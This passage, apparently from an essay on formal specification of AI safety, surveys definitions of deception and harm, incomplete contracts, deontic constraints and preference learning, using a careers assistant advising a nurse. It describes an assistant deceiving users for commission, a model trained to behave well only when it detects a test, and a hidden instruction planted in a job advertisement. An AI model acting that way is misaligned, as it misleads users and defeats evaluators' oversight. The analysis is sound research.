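If S always defends, T's best reply is to attack only when S retreats. A weak S then earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. T acts as if S were strong but would have attacked if it had known S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, S would switch to the honest policy and earn 3 every time, so S intends to prevent the attack. A weak S therefore deceives T by defending.

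This definition handles some hard cases well. It covers the one-sided list of reasons to resign, because it requires a false belief but not a false statement. It also covers careless claims. Suppose an assistant that earns a commission on new jobs tells every nurse that her hospital is planning redundancies. The assistant would say this whether or not it was true, so by the definition it does not believe the claim. If the claim is false and a nurse resigns because of it, the assistant has deceived her.

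But suppose the nurse accepts the claim and would stay in her job either way. Her decision doesn't depend on the claim, so under the definition she doesn't believe it and nobody has deceived her, though most people would say that the assistant lied to her. We can fix this by adding other decisions that the claim affects, such as whether she warns her colleagues, but the model must then include every decision that a false belief might influence.

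Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible setting of a game for deception. Its answer is always correct for the given model. The war game has only two settings, and their other game has six. To run the same check on the assistant, we would need a model of how each user would act on learning each relevant fact, and of how the assistant's policy would change if its replies had different effects. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every setting may become intractable in realistic problems.

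Their second game shows the problem with the rule against influencing decisions. T tries to guess a number that only S can see. S usually gains if T is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong guess. A training method that removed S's influence over T prevented deception, but S learned nothing useful, because influencing T was the only way to earn a reward. A method that rejected only deceptive policies produced an honest S that reported the number. The nurse also needs an assistant that influences her decision honestly.

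### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm of an action is the average of

max(0, U_default − U_actual),

where both utilities are for the same person in the same circumstances. Cases in which the action helped count as zero, so they do not cancel out the harm to others.

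One of their examples is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Eighty per cent of patients survive under either treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but 10 per cent of patients given treatment 2 die when they would have survived untreated. Survival rates alone cannot explain why doctors prefer treatment 1.

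The definition also distinguishes avoiding harm from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment and can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never chooses this trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return, because it does not count losses that the market would have caused anyway.

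Checking for harm requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Suppose a large, perfectly run trial found that 70 per cent of nurses who left their jobs were content a year later, compared with 50 per cent of those who stayed. Let utility be 1 for a nurse who is content and 0 otherwise. Leaving may have harmed nobody, if everyone who would have been content after staying was also content after leaving. Or it may have harmed 30 per cent, if every discontented leaver would have been content after staying. Both cases would produce the same trial results, so from those results we can prove only that the expected harm is at most 0.3.

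Richens and colleagues also prove a result about objectives that depend only on actions, circumstances and outcomes. These include rewards learned from human feedback. Under mild assumptions, the causes of outcomes can change so that maximising any such objective leads to needless harm, even if developers retrain the system after the change. Good behaviour under present conditions therefore does not guarantee that an assistant will avoid harm after conditions change.

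### Harm compared with a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare, severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took it, so by the first definition there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

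1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their definition of causation lets us hold some facts fixed when we imagine the alternative. This matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In their example, a man dies of a heart attack just before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so if we only compare the two outcomes, we find no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, if the assistant persuades the nurse to resign in March and her hospital closes in April, the advice can still have harmed her, even though she would have been out of work by May anyway.

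The default level is meant to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. A man who decides not to give a friend some golf clubs does not harm the friend. A customer in the United States who leaves no tip arguably harms the waiter, whose income depends on tips. The two cases have the same causal structure, and Beckers and colleagues distinguish them only by what the other person could reasonably expect. They give no general method for choosing this level and accept that reasonable people may choose differently.

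The assistant might know about a better vacancy and not mention it to the nurse. This omission harms her if the default is the outcome she would reach with a good careers adviser, but not if it is the outcome she would reach alone.

Whether advice counts as harmful can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose the assistant advises the nurse to stay, which turns out moderately badly, but resigning at once would have been worse. If the model includes only these two options, the advice did no harm. If it also includes looking for a new job before resigning, and that would have gone well, the advice did harm her, provided she ended up below the default level.

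Richens and colleagues reply that this definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and is intractable for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues agree that deciding harm is computationally hard in general, but expect the models used in practice to have few variables. That expectation is plausible for a single car accident, but much less so for an assistant that gives advice about careers, marriages and medicine.

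### Disagreement that remains when the facts are known

Richens and colleagues let an agent weigh harm more heavily than benefit by maximising U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is a weight that somebody must choose. They applied this to a model of the drug aripiprazole. With λ = 0, the best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ = 100 it was 17.3. A lower dose could reduce the harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the drug's effect. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but few choices between harm and benefit are this easy.

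Suppose leaving brings the nurse an average of 4 more units of benefit and 1.5 more units of harm than staying. The score for leaving minus the score for staying is then 4 − 1.5(1 + λ), which is 1 if λ = 1 and −0.5 if λ = 2. Two advisers who agree on every fact but use different values of λ could therefore give opposite advice. The calculation also leaves out her patients, who may suffer if she goes.

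The nurse could choose λ for herself, but she cannot settle how much weight her patients should get. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on results in economics to argue that a coherent measure of social welfare cannot rest only on individuals' assessments of their own welfare. People must also make collective judgements about which values to pursue, so any choice will conflict with somebody's values.

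### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument concerns new situations. A complete contract would specify what an employee gets for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one, because they cannot foresee every circumstance and drafting terms for all those they can foresee costs too much. Some terms also depend on facts that a court could not verify. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, does not cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

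Developers have the same problems when they write a reward function, which assigns a score to an AI system's actions. A robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path if breaking the vase does not affect its score. A person with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because law and social custom add implied terms to the contract and the person can predict being blamed or having to pay for the damage.

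A general rule such as "change as little as possible" does not replace these implied terms. The vase may not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, but it may if it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that writing all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn.

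This argument comes from experience and no theorem supports it, but it is convincing for an assistant, which meets many more kinds of situation than the robot. However, the proposed solution does not provide a specification that could be used in a proof. Proving that the assistant never does anything the community would condemn would require a formal model of the community's judgements, and the accuracy of that model would be part of the trusted base.

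A gap in a specification is not always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. The shopping agent's specification omits vases, which is harmless because the agent can only spend money.

### What unlimited proving power would change

Suppose a machine could instantly prove or refute any formal statement that its axioms settle. It would remove the computational obstacles, but much of each difficulty would remain:

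| Difficulty | What the machine could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings and mental states | Check every setting of a given causal game for deception | Modelling how people understand replies, and what the assistant would do if things were different |
| Comparison | Calculate harm in a causal model of any size | Finding the right model, and choosing a default |
| Disagreement | Derive the consequences of each value of λ | Choosing λ, and deciding whose interests count |
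| New situations | Cover infinitely many situations that the model can describe | Situations that the model cannot describe |

Better science could reduce what remains in the first two rows, apart from the choice of a default. People would still disagree about values even with a perfect model of the world.

### Norms that agree on every test

Instead of writing a specification, developers could try testing whether the assistant follows the right norms. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what such tests can establish. Suppose one assistant always puts the nurse's interests first. Another does the same whenever a conversation looks like a test, but otherwise favours employers that pay its owner. If the evaluators see only conversations that look like tests, the two assistants have the same probability of producing any given set of results, so no analysis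 of those results can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that two such norms are possible, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility. It does not apply if evidence about the assistant's internals, or about how developers built it, rules out the second norm. To show that the assumption can hold in practice, Santos-Grueiro trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

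Making tests more like ordinary use limits how much the assistant's behavior can differ between them. Let I be the information, in nats, that cues give the assistant about whether it is being tested. If test and use are equally likely, the probability of any kind of reply can differ between them by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require I to be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is probably far too small to confirm by measurement.

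### Ruling out catastrophe without capturing all values

*Safety first* describes Dalrymple's **deontic sufficiency hypothesis** as a way to avoid most of these difficulties. The hypothesis is that a modest set of constraints could prevent AI from causing a catastrophe without capturing everything that people value. *Safety first* quotes his plan to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of "value".

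One reason to prefer constraints to objectives is that objectives can require a lot of information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much information an objective must carry to identify a safe outcome that the system can reach. If each safe outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being reachable, the system would have to try about 100 on average to find one that is. A constraint must exclude every catastrophic outcome, but it doesn't have to select an outcome to pursue.

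*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* discusses how the constraints might forbid an AI system from crossing the boundaries of people and other living systems. Dalrymple hopes to define these boundaries with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as saying that such constraints might protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

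Supporters of the hypothesis would have to show three things:

- Someone can write the constraints in a formal language, using quantities that a world model can predict.
- Every catastrophe violates at least one of them.
- They permit enough useful work that people would choose to use systems that obey them.

The second claim is the hardest to establish. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses doubt that any finite set of rules would be enough. One problem is that individually harmless actions can add up to serious harm. If an assistant persuaded one nurse to resign, it would not be a catastrophe, but if it persuaded half the nurses in a country to resign in the same month, many patients could die. A rule about single conversations would not cover this, and a rule about the combined effect would need a model of the health service.

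The hypothesis could still be true, because it requires much less than a complete specification. It can hold without a rule for whether a tip is due or how much risk the nurse should take. For the same reason, proving that an assistant obeys the constraints would not show that it is honest with her.

### Excluding attacks that nobody has listed

Another reply comes from software security. A specification can exclude attacks its writers never thought of, because it describes what the system may do instead of listing what attackers might try. Take the proof that the shopping agent never spends more than 10. An attacker who could run any code inside the agent could make it spend 11. The proof shows that no input makes the agent spend more than 10, so an attacker who can only supply inputs cannot gain that much control, whatever method they use.

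This argument works for almost any specification, even a weak one, as long as an attacker with full control could violate it. As with any proof, the model must be accurate, and attacks that don't violate the specification are still possible.

Suppose the assistant runs in a verified framework that sends replies only to the user who asked. The nurse shares a job advertisement containing a hidden instruction to recommend a particular agency. The proof guarantees that the instruction cannot make the assistant send her messages to the agency. But the assistant may still recommend the agency, because the rule does not restrict what replies say. Extending the proof to honest advice would return us to the original problem of writing a specification that every dishonest recommendation violates.

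### Learning the specification

Developers could also have an AI system learn the specification from data about what people want, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe several difficulties with this. Data from most sources fit more than one account of a person's preferences, and even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity. If the nurse stays in her job for ten years, she may like it, fear unemployment, or not know that other hospitals are hiring. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions built into the system about how people choose, and the learned specification is usually hard for people to inspect.

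A system can instead remain uncertain about what people want. In **cooperative inverse reinforcement learning**, a person and an AI system play a game in which they share a reward that only the person knows. The system therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the nurse mainly wants security and a 40 per cent chance that she mainly wants a change. The right advice is worth 10 and the wrong advice −10. Advising her to stay is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If asking a question subtracts 1 and she answers it accurately, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask.

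But suppose the nurse wants to protect her patients from her manager, and the assistant has assigned this possibility a probability of zero. No answer can then raise that probability, and the assistant will interpret whatever she says as a wish for security or for change. It can also misunderstand her if it takes a polite "I'm fine" literally.

A proof that the assistant benefits her would therefore have to assume that her real preferences are among those it considers, and that it accurately models how her words and choices reflect them. Developers would need evidence for both assumptions and would still have to decide what the assistant should do when her preferences conflict with her patients' needs.

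Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two proposed rules give different results. An AI system might point out that one rule permits the one-sided list of reasons to resign and another forbids it. People could then choose between the rules by looking at an actual reply, which is easier than judging a formula. This would find many errors, but it would not show that the chosen rule covers every important case.
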